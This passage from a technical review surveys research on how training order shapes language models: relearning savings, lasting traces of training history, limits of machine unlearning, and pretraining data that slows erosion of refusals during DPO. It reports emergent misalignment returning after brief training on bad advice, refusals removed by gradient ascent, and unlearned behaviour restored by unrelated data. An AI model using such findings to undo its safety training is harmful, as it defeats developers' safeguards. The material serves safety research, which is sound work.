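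*Capability Traps in DPO*, an ICML 2026 paper that appears to be a later version of the same study, still reports lasting harm from the indirect route. According to its summary, a brief period of aggressive training damages mathematics and formatting, and the damage persists after the setting returns to the gentler value. The January version reported damage to logic and formatting. The formatting result is more secure because it appears in both versions, while the effect on logic should be treated as provisional.

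A stronger test would train a model at β = 0.01 until its scores settle, then make two copies. One would go to β = 0.02 and back, while the other stayed at 0.01 for the same number of steps. Both would keep the same reference model, because resetting it after the first phase would let the model drift further from where it began. With a few hundred questions per ability instead of three, a remaining difference between the copies would be much better evidence of hysteresis.

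## What remains after a behaviour is trained away

When Huang and colleagues trained safe answers into Gemma-2-2B and then trained them out, the safety score returned to its starting value, but the safe answers remained more likely than before training. A model with only four possible answers shows how the score can be the same despite such a difference, and how the difference can speed up relearning.

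### Equal scores from different models

A hypothetical model gives one of four answers to a harmful request. Answers a and b are safe, and c and d are unsafe. Each answer has its own logit and starts with a probability of 25%, so the safety score is 50%. Training on a raises the score to 90%. Training on c and d in equal amounts then brings it back to 50%.

| Answer | At the start | After training in and out |
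|---|---|---|
| a (safe) | 25% | 41% |
| b (safe) | 25% | 9% |
| c (unsafe) | 25% | 25% |
| d (unsafe) | 25% | 25% |

The two columns have the same score because moving probability from b to a doesn't change the total for safe answers. But training on a now raises the score 44% faster at first than it did originally, and the score gets from 50% to 70% in 1.43 units of training instead of 1.64.

Savings express this difference as a fraction:

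savings = 1 − (cost of relearning) / (cost of first learning)

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the idea of savings in 1885 to study human memory. In this example, the savings are 13% with a target of 70%. With a target of 90%, relearning takes 6.24 units, slightly more than the original 6.13, because answer b has become rare and a has to supply nearly all of the safe probability. A figure for savings, like any switching cost, is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

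### Training in, out and in again

Huang and colleagues looked for savings in real models by training a behaviour in, out and in again. They started the last stage from a checkpoint whose score had returned to the baseline. To find it, they narrowed the reversal to a window of 128 steps and tested every step in it. They allowed the score to differ from the baseline by half a percentage point for safety and film-review sentiment, and by three points for emergent misalignment, which they measured on only 44 prompts.

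In all three settings, models relearned the behaviour faster after a longer first stage, on average over three seeds. For emergent misalignment, models that seemed realigned after training on benign data returned to broad misbehaviour after a few steps of training on bad advice.

The matching is less exact than the tolerances suggest. With 1,000 sampled answers, a measured score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, about three times the permitted mismatch. With 44 answers, a score of 10% has a standard error of 4.5 points. Picking the best match from many noisy measurements makes the scores look closer than they are. But there is no obvious reason why this noise would favour models with longer first stages, so it probably doesn't explain the trend.

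A more important difficulty is that two models can have equal scores while one already assigns a higher probability to the third-stage data. Huang and colleagues found this with safe answers in Gemma-2-2B, as described earlier, and the table adds the other behaviours they tested. It shows the log-probability per token of the first-stage data once the score had returned to baseline, averaged over three seeds. Values closer to zero mean higher probability.

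| First-stage data | No first stage | 128 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.07 | −1.04 |
| Bad advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.10 | −2.14 |
| Positive reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.87 | −2.86 |
| Negative reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.91 | −2.90 |

Matching the models on score therefore removes the most obvious head start but leaves one in likelihood. This is consistent with real savings, because the extra likelihood is a plausible form for the memory to take. Testing whether anything else is involved would require matching the models on likelihood as well.

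The table may also overstate how much of the difference comes from the first stage. The "no first stage" column describes the original model, which also skipped the reverse stage. Training on negative reviews probably makes positive ones more likely too, since both are film reviews. The rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence, but it is large only for safe answers. Even for those, a longer first stage may have needed a longer reversal, which would have given the model more practice on the same prompts. Comparison with a model trained only on the reverse data would help separate these effects.

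### Where savings lie and how long they last

In *Lost but not erased*, a speech recognition study with a stronger control, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated why people adopted abroad as children can relearn the sounds of a birth language they no longer understand. They trained models with 109 million weights on German speech, switched abruptly to French, and later returned to German. As controls, they also taught German to models that had learned only French and to models that had learned English and then French.

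Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the German-first models predicted the next piece of German text correctly only 25.9% of the time. They scored 25.4% with randomly shuffled inputs, so the real audio had become almost useless to them. Their final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the French-only models.

The German test combined the current encoder, which processes the sound, with the original German decoder, which produces the text. The old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but the encoder may have retained information about German.

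Relearning suggests that some effect of the early German training remained. The German-first models reached 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models, and in 12.8% fewer than the models that had started with English. Starting with English therefore saved less than 2% of the steps the French-only models needed, so most of the German-first models' savings came from earlier exposure to German rather than from learning another language first.

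To locate the savings, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between German-first and French-only models. They briefly trained parts of the transplanted layers on French so that the pieces worked together, then taught both models German. The German-first advantage was smallest after they exchanged the first four of the encoder's 12 layers. These layers process sound before the network has sorted it into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared, but according to the main text, the exchange removed a significant fraction of it.

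Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers keep traces of earlier training because changing them would disrupt the later layers that depend on them, so the network reuses much of what is there when it learns French. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so a shrinking rate cannot explain the result.

Plantinga and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of German speech. The German-first models stayed slightly more similar to German-only models than French-only models were, and this extra similarity levelled off after about 15,000 updates in French. On average, it was greatest after 5,000 to 6,700 updates of initial German training and fell slightly with more German training. Huang and colleagues, however, found that savings in relearning grew with the length of the first stage. The two findings may not conflict, since Plantinga and colleagues did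 not test whether relearning speed also peaks.

A trace that levels off over one training run could still fade over a longer one. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed small transformers for up to ten million steps of fine-tuning. The models had learned an artificial grammar that expands one symbol into 16 tokens over four levels, with six alternative rules for each symbol at each level. The researchers then deleted half of the rules and fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only the other half. The deleted rules were absent from the new data, but the data did not contradict them.

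The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but when one appeared in the context, they could still interpret it and predict what should follow. Internally, they represented it almost identically to a surviving rule with the same meaning. This ability began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

Suppression and decay depend differently on the learning rate η. During suppression, the gradient keeps pushing the weights in roughly the same direction, so after t steps they have moved a distance proportional to ηt. Luo and colleagues attribute the later decay to noise in the updates. Because this noise keeps changing direction, it moves the weights a distance proportional only to η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for decay. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression ten times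 slower and decay a hundred times slower. Experiments at three learning rates, spanning a factor of ten, fitted both predictions.

In another test, the researchers removed the training pressure on tokens that were already very unlikely. The models' internal representations still decayed on the same schedule, so the decay did not come from pushing those tokens' probabilities ever lower. A sufficiently strong pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the representations. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, destroyed them sooner.

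To measure relearning, Luo and colleagues then took checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning run, trained each one on the full grammar again, and counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in use at a given level. (In the full grammar they make up 50%.) Checkpoints from later in the run took longer to relearn the rules.

Before the representations decayed, models relearned the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. From the latest checkpoint, they relearned only the top level faster than an untrained network, and the other three took longer. Models never relearned the lowest level faster, because an untrained network learns it almost immediately, while a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. All these relearning times come from one seed.

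Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, so their decay explains only part of the slowdown. Continued fine-tuning also made the deleted rules less and less likely, so relearning had more suppression to undo.

The same pattern appeared in a model with 34 million weights that had learned from documents mixing English and French. When Luo and colleagues continued training it on English alone, it largely stopped writing French in under 100 steps. After 100 steps it could recover French almost immediately, but after 1,000 it needed nearly as much training to relearn it as a model that had learned only English. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, suppression and decay were distinct in only some tests.

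How long savings last evidently varies, since the speech models kept some after more than 15,000 updates in French. Measured savings also depend on when the reversal stops. Huang and colleagues stopped once the score reached its baseline, when most of the savings had probably not yet faded. Their results show that a recently reversed behaviour can return quickly, but not that it could still do so after long training on something else.

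### History that survives the same final training

Relearning experiments detect hidden differences by their effects. Mutlu instead compared the internal activity of paired networks. One network in each pair learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits with identical batches.

The comparison used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each test image and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same table for the other network. Then

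CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, the method records how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images, then compares the two sets of similarities. A value of 1 means that they agree perfectly, apart from overall scale. Reordering a network's neurons does not change the result, so CKA avoids a problem that makes weights hard to compare directly.

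Mutlu averaged the CKA of two layers and subtracted the average from 1, so that 0 means no difference. In the 16 pairs with matching accuracy, the average difference was 0.139.

The disagreement on about 3% of test images is close to the maximum possible for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates of common training, the two groups had average accuracies of 98.60% and 98.48% across all 20 pairs. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the average disagreement could not exceed the sum of their error rates, 2.9%. The paired networks disagreed on 2.7% of images. If these figures come from the same images, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

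Further training did not remove the difference. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the average representation difference was 0.153 after 10,000 common updates and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few to establish that the difference grows, and Mutlu claims only that it did not shrink towards zero. The difference also appeared when the first two phases used the same ten digits at different rotations, so it does not depend on splitting the labels between phases.

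Most of this difference seems to come from how the networks arrange information rather than how much they retain. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their activations. With 500 examples per digit, average accuracies for the two histories differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 50 examples, the gap was about 0.6 points, so history had a small effect on learning when data were scarce.

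Mutlu reports no CKA baseline for networks trained on the tasks in the same order but with different random seeds. Two networks that both learned 0–4 before 5–9, with their examples shuffled differently, might also differ by about 0.14. The experiment shows that some effect of early training survives a long common phase, but not how much of that effect comes from task order. It also uses only small networks and MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits.

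*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) provides evidence that training order itself can leave a lasting trace in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, each containing questions and answers about different famous people. They replaced the people's names with random strings or phrases so that pretraining offered no clues. Afterwards, they asked a new kind of question about each alias and recorded the model's activations.

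When the average activations for each of the six datasets were projected onto a plane, they lay roughly along a straight line, in the order of training. Separate runs with different aliases gave nearly parallel lines. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, could tell aliases in the first dataset from those in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to train it.

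The position of a dataset's average on the line depends partly on how recently the model trained on that dataset and partly on the number of epochs. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier datasets again, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end of the line. Tripling the number of epochs on a dataset also moved its average further in that direction.

The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together. This training did not reward keeping the datasets apart, but the probe could still distinguish the first from the sixth with about 63% accuracy (chance is 50%). Probes did no better than chance when the data was mixed from the start. This control links the remaining signal to the original training order more directly than anything in Mutlu's experiment.

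The signal remained at most positions in the text when the researchers matched examples on 13 measures, such as confidence and activation size, that could have explained it simply. They did not identify the mechanism. In a version with two stages, they also fine-tuned the model to report in which stage it had learned about an alias, and it answered correctly 79.8% of the time for aliases left out of this extra training. The model can therefore use this information, although nobody has shown that a model does so without such training.

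### Why unlearning depends on earlier stages

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, such as private records, without retraining the whole model. The usual ideal is retrain equivalence, in which the model behaves like one trained from scratch without those data. Many practical methods are local, meaning they use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that local methods cannot generally reach this ideal if the model was trained in stages.

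In the earlier example with two weights, training from (0, 0) to convergence on A then B ended at (0.64, −0.48), while B then A ended at (1, 0). Suppose a developer wants to remove A. Training on B alone would have left the weights at (0, 0), so that is the target for removal. The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase A's loss.

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance between w₁ and 1 by 1.1. The model that learned A last has w₁ = 1, where A's loss is flat, so its weights do not move. In the other model, w₁ falls from 0.64 to about −0.03 after 11 steps, which is close to the target of 0, but further steps move it away again. This model never reaches (0, 0) because A's loss does not depend on its second weight, w₂, which stays at −0.48.

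Yu and colleagues prove a more general result for linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each stage fits its data while penalising movement from the previous weights. Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same k examples, which form the rows of a table X.

The proof follows the difference Δ between the two models' weights. Both models ascend the same quadratic loss, so the part of the gradient that depends on the correct answers is identical and cancels. After t steps,

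Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀,  with  M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The part of Δ₀ that affects predictions on the forgotten examples grows exponentially. The rest stays as it was. If the data come from continuous distributions, the growing part is almost certainly not zero, so the models' predictions on a large enough test set eventually diverge exponentially too. The retrained model makes only one set of predictions. Once the two unlearned models are far enough apart, at most one of them can be acceptably close to it.

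The theorem assumes both models are trained for the same number of steps, and the divergence it guarantees may appear only after many steps. In practice, developers usually stop early to avoid ruining the model, and at that point both versions might still be close to the target.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested short unlearning runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or fourth, while the other three kept their order. They then trained each model for one epoch to unlearn the refusals. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusals fell under gradient ascent. A negative number means refusals became more likely.

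| Position of refusal stage | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. Yu and colleagues also tried two gentler local methods, and in the published scores this pattern holds for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (The text of the paper mentions only one exception.)

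This recency effect can occur without hidden memory. A language model that has just fitted its refusals has small gradients on them, as the two-weight model did on A after learning it last, so gradient ascent starts slowly. Stronger evidence for hidden memory is that pairs of Llama models diverged during unlearning, although they began it with nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the author facts.

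Side effects also depended on the order. Under gradient ascent, Llama-2-13B's accuracy on school mathematics rose by 12 to 36 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-14B, the change was between a loss of 23 points and a gain of 6. These scores have no error bars, so seed noise may account for some of the spread.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two phrasings of a harmful answer and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent to remove one of the harmful phrasings. In four of the orders, only that phrasing became unlikely, but in the other two, the other harmful phrasing did as well. Testing only for the targeted phrasing would have missed this difference.

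Hu and colleagues found that training on small amounts of loosely related, harmless data can restore what a model had apparently unlearned. Huang and colleagues cite this result and propose the explanation that the four-answer model illustrates. Unlearning may make a whole group of answers rare without changing their relative probabilities, so the old answer is still the most likely one in its group when later training makes the group more common again.

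The impossibility result applies only to methods that have neither the remaining training data nor the model's history. It does not cover methods that use the remaining data, prepare for unlearning during the original training, or rely on stronger assumptions to certify the unlearning. A developer who saved a checkpoint from just before the unwanted stage could go back to it and repeat the later stages without the unwanted data. There would be less training to repeat if the unwanted stage came late, so data that may have to be removed are easiest to handle in a late stage.

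## How earlier training changes the response to later training

In relearning and unlearning experiments, the later training directly targets the old behaviour. More often, a developer trains a model for something else, such as mathematics or user preferences, and old behaviours weaken as a side effect. Two checkpoints with the same test scores before this training can differ in how readily they learn the new task (plasticity) and how much of their old behaviour survives (robustness).

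### Image networks that did not recover

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, reported that image classifiers trained too long on blurred photographs at the start did not fully recover when given sharp ones, much as a child whose cataract is removed too late may never regain normal sight in that eye. They blurred small photographs by shrinking them from 32 pixels a side to 8 and enlarging them again. Each network trained on the blurred photographs for a set number of epochs, then on sharp ones for 160 more. If the blurring lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen sharp images throughout, and its error rate was up to three times as high. Blurring for 40 epochs did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or none late in training.

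Other disturbances, including turning the images upside down and scrambling the labels, had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about images from noise but learns from blurred photographs that images have no fine detail.

Ash and Adams (2020) studied a related problem caused by warm-starting. A network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it tends to end up less accurate than one trained on the full dataset from the start.

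*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced both effects and traced much of them to a learning rate that had become too small by the second phase of training. In the main runs the rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, so after 140 epochs of corrupted images the clean phase began at about 0.0014. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when the clean data arrived eliminated the performance loss from warm-starting and most of the loss from corrupted images.

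Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, and concluded that a falling rate could not be the cause of it. Their result is compatible with Pawlak's if the constant rate was too low for recovery. Pawlak found that restarting at a higher rate gave higher accuracy, and that restarting at 0.001 could widen the gap.

The remaining damage can be hard to see in an overall score. When Pawlak corrupted the early images of only some classes, the finished network often mistook clean classes for the corrupted ones, even when its total accuracy was high. Corruptions that destroyed local structure lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, while changes in brightness or colour did not lower it. Warm-starting on only 2% of the images was worse than starting on badly corrupted ones.

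### More pretraining and a worse finished model

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when it improves the model before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed like a model with half as much pretraining. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

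The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. It also depended on the task. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill but made the model forget more of some old ones.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, and the pretraining loss has curvature c in that direction. Near the end of pretraining the slope is small, so the loss rises by about

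½cd²

Suppose more pretraining lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but doubles c from 1 to 2. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by 0.2, the final loss is 3.02 after the shorter pretraining and 2.99 after the longer, so the extra pretraining still helps. If it moves them by 0.4, the losses are 3.08 and 3.11, so the extra pretraining hurts. Whether a checkpoint is overtrained therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights as well as on the checkpoint itself.

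Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining, and with enough noise the most heavily pretrained models ended up worse than those pretrained on fewer tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower learning rate limited the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

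### Is the cause the number of tokens or the learning rate?

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so each later checkpoint had been trained on more tokens and had a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate was the main cause of catastrophic overtraining.

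Their argument starts from how gradient descent behaves near a minimum. If the loss has curvature c, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. When c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights leave the region. At a rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is below 20, but at 0.01 the limit is 200. Lowering the rate therefore lets a model settle in sharper regions, where later changes do more damage. (This limit is exact for plain gradient descent, and only a guide for the noisy, adaptive optimizers that language models use.)

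Two of the five pretraining runs that Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness, which they estimated by adding noise to the weights, stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, both should have risen steadily. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Developers may change other things in the same phase, such as the data mixture.

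The small models from 2025 are harder to explain this way, because the learning rate fell to zero in all of them. But a longer run with the same schedule spends more steps at every learning rate, including the low ones, so those experiments did not fully separate the two causes either.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* because they changed how the models were trained. Their team overlaps with the one that reported catastrophic overtraining, so this is not an independent replication. They again found that sensitivity grew with pretraining under the standard recipe. They then tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss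 stays low when the weights change slightly.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code. At equal loss on the code, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 in models pretrained with the standard recipe and by 0.1 in models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM's advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss. Higher peak learning rates during pretraining also reduced forgetting, as did lowering the rate over a shorter final period. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

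Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) roughly doubles the computation per training step, but a short phase of it may be enough to reduce forgetting. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, using either SAM or the usual optimizer. When they later fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, the SAM version forgot 31% less. Fragility therefore depends at least partly on how pretraining ends, and more tokens do not inevitably increase it.

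A pretraining setting can also improve the fine-tuned model even though it raises the pretraining loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight decay during pretraining. For an OLMo-2-1B model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average score after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. They measured plasticity by this final score, which cannot distinguish a model that learns more readily from one that started out better at those tasks.

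The learning rate of the later stage matters too. Rofin and colleagues found that, among four models with a billion weights, those fine-tuned at higher rates lost more general ability, even when the fine-tuning loss was the same. A high rate is therefore useful for removing the effects of early training, as in Pawlak's experiments, but harmful when the goal is to preserve them.

### Six endings to the same pretraining run

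In the experiment by Lu and colleagues from the first section, identical later training removes one particular behaviour from some models faster than from others. This effect is narrower than general fragility, which affects everything a model knows.

The experiment used six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of training. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a single source: web text, web text with a different filter, writing about values and model conduct, safety text, mathematical text, or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those replies. All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusals, followed by the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. The DPO data rewarded generally helpful answers and did not target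 refusals.

The main measure is erosion, the refusal rate on harmful requests after SFT minus the rate after DPO. Lu and colleagues also ran SFT and DPO on the original checkpoint without extra pretraining. The table gives erosion in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds and excluding prompts that overlap with the safety text.

| Test | No extra pretraining | Web text last | Safety text last |
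|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Extra web text alone reduced erosion by 5.6 points, and safety text reduced it by a further 8.2.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. After DPO, the order reversed, with the web branch at about 57% and the safety branch at about 64%. This reversal cannot happen under identical training in the one-logit model, where the score determines everything. The gap between the branches was also several times larger than the variation between seeds, so the branches probably differed in some way that the refusal score did not measure.

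The safety branch's loss may have been smaller because it refused by wider margins after SFT. Lu and colleagues tested the models with greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most likely next token. A model that favours refusing by 55% to 45% and one that favours it by 95% to 5% would then both refuse every time, but a small update could make only the first stop refusing. Wider margins would still be an effect of training history, much like the extra likelihood of safe answers that Huang and colleagues found after a reversal. Comparing the probability of refusal on each prompt before DPO would test this explanation.

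The branches' equal capability scores should get less weight. The models had little pretraining and scored about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would give with four options per question, so the test can reveal little about differences between them.

Lu and colleagues' count of refusals is more reliable. They searched the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", then checked the results with WildGuard, a trained model that classifies answers by their meaning. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of answers. On a wider set of five tests, they reported average advantages of 9.3 and 8.2 points for the safety branch.

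### Which text helps, and whether it must come last

Most of the other endings gave little protection. The second kind of web text and the mathematical text did not help. The writing about values had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so copying refusal phrases is unlikely to explain why the safety text gave protection.

Synthetic educational text is an exception. It reduced erosion strongly on XSTest, somewhat on BeaverTails and only slightly on AdvBench. After DPO, this branch's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). With three seeds, this is weak evidence that the rates were equal, but it suggests that text without a safety focus can give some of the same protection.

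To test whether the order of training matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of the second kind of web text. They trained one branch on the safety text first and the other on the web text first.

| Test | Points lost, safety text last | Points lost, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
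| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The two branches saw the same data in different orders, yet their results differ by 15 points on average. When web text followed the safety text, the result was close to that of the branches without safety text. This order dependence lasted through a full round of SFT. It could also be a form of recency, since 500 million tokens of web text removed most of the benefit.

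### Reinforcement learning and a second model

The same contrast appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. The web and safety branches reached similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%), but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. In a second task, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy was about 40% in both branches, and refusal fell 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch.

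Equal learning matters here because the safety branch might otherwise have kept its refusals simply by changing less. In one pair of DPO runs, the weights of both branches moved by almost the same relative amount, which also suggests that the safety branch did not change less.

In Pythia-1B, DPO lowered the refusal rate of the web branch by 25.3 points, from 84.3% to 59.0%, and that of the safety branch by 10.5 points, from 79.6% to 69.1%. Although the branches were not well matched after SFT, the one that started lower again finished higher. Human preference data from Chatbot Arena also gave the safety branch an advantage, but of only 2.3 points. That dataset was smaller, and the DPO run was about a third as long.

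### Why the effect may not appear in a fully trained model

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from later checkpoints, keeping the final window at 500 million tokens. Protection here is the web branch's erosion minus the safety branch's. The first figure is 9.1 instead of 8.2 because these figures use all the prompts.

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection |
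|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The middle result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it is compatible with no effect. At 4 trillion tokens, the safety branch refused no more than the web branch after DPO, except on AdvBench, where both refused nearly everything and the safety branch refused a negligible 0.2 points more.

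They attribute the decline to the window's share of earlier training. To check this, they shortened the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens (0.1%) but had almost vanished with 5 million (0.01%). This fits their explanation, but a smaller window also contains less safety text in absolute terms. The most informative test would give the 4-trillion-token model a window of about 1%, or 40 billion tokens. A final phase of that size is not unusual, since Watts and colleagues used an extra phase of 50 billion tokens to test SAM.

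The protection also had drawbacks. In the main experiment, the safety branch refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety branch had therefore kept a broad tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognise harm. The increase in unnecessary refusals did not appear in Pythia, so it may not be inevitable.

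### Mixing later data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model retains a skill better if its pretraining includes the relevant data. Their main models had 135 million weights. They pretrained the models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on a smaller post-training dataset, such as music text, and finally on an unrelated dataset, such as chemistry text. For some models, they also included part or all of the post-training dataset once during pretraining.

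When the second stage was run until its loss stopped improving, all the models finished it with nearly the same loss on music. A developer who compared them at that point would have seen almost no reason to prefer one over another. After the chemistry stage, however, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less.

These models had seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues also held the total constant. Every model saw each music example once, either during pretraining or in the second stage. Moving data into pretraining raised the loss on music immediately after the second stage but lowered it after the chemistry stage. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. This makes sense for a developer who cares about both losses, but they also report that retention improved consistently as more of the data moved into pretraining.

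Their explanation involves features that only the post-training data use. Suppose the network represents such a feature with strength s = uv, the product of two weights in successive layers. If the correct strength is 1 and the two weights are equal, training changes s at the rate

2s(1 − s)

At s = 0 this rate is zero, so the feature never grows. Post-training can then reduce the loss only by changing features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning can overwrite those changes. Early exposure makes s nonzero, so post-training can strengthen this separate feature instead. Fine-tuning on chemistry data that never activate the feature then leaves it unchanged.

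A real network rarely starts at exactly zero, so the advantage is usually faster learning. In this equation, s takes 1.1 units of training to reach 0.5 from 0.1, and 6.9 units from one millionth. The formal result shows only that the model without early exposure forgets at least as much as the model with it.

Replay and dropout during post-training also improved the small models' balance between learning the last task and retaining the earlier one. Replay mixed in general web text as 1% of the data, and dropout switched off random parts of the network at each step. The best results came from combining them with early exposure.

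Results were less consistent in models with one billion weights. Early exposure still helped models retain what they had learned from music text and from Tulu-3, a broad instruction dataset. For FLAN, another instruction dataset, it did not noticeably improve retention but did preserve general ability. Replay did little for retention but helped preserve general ability. Dropout improved retention but often reduced general ability, which Feng and colleagues attribute to poorly tuned settings.

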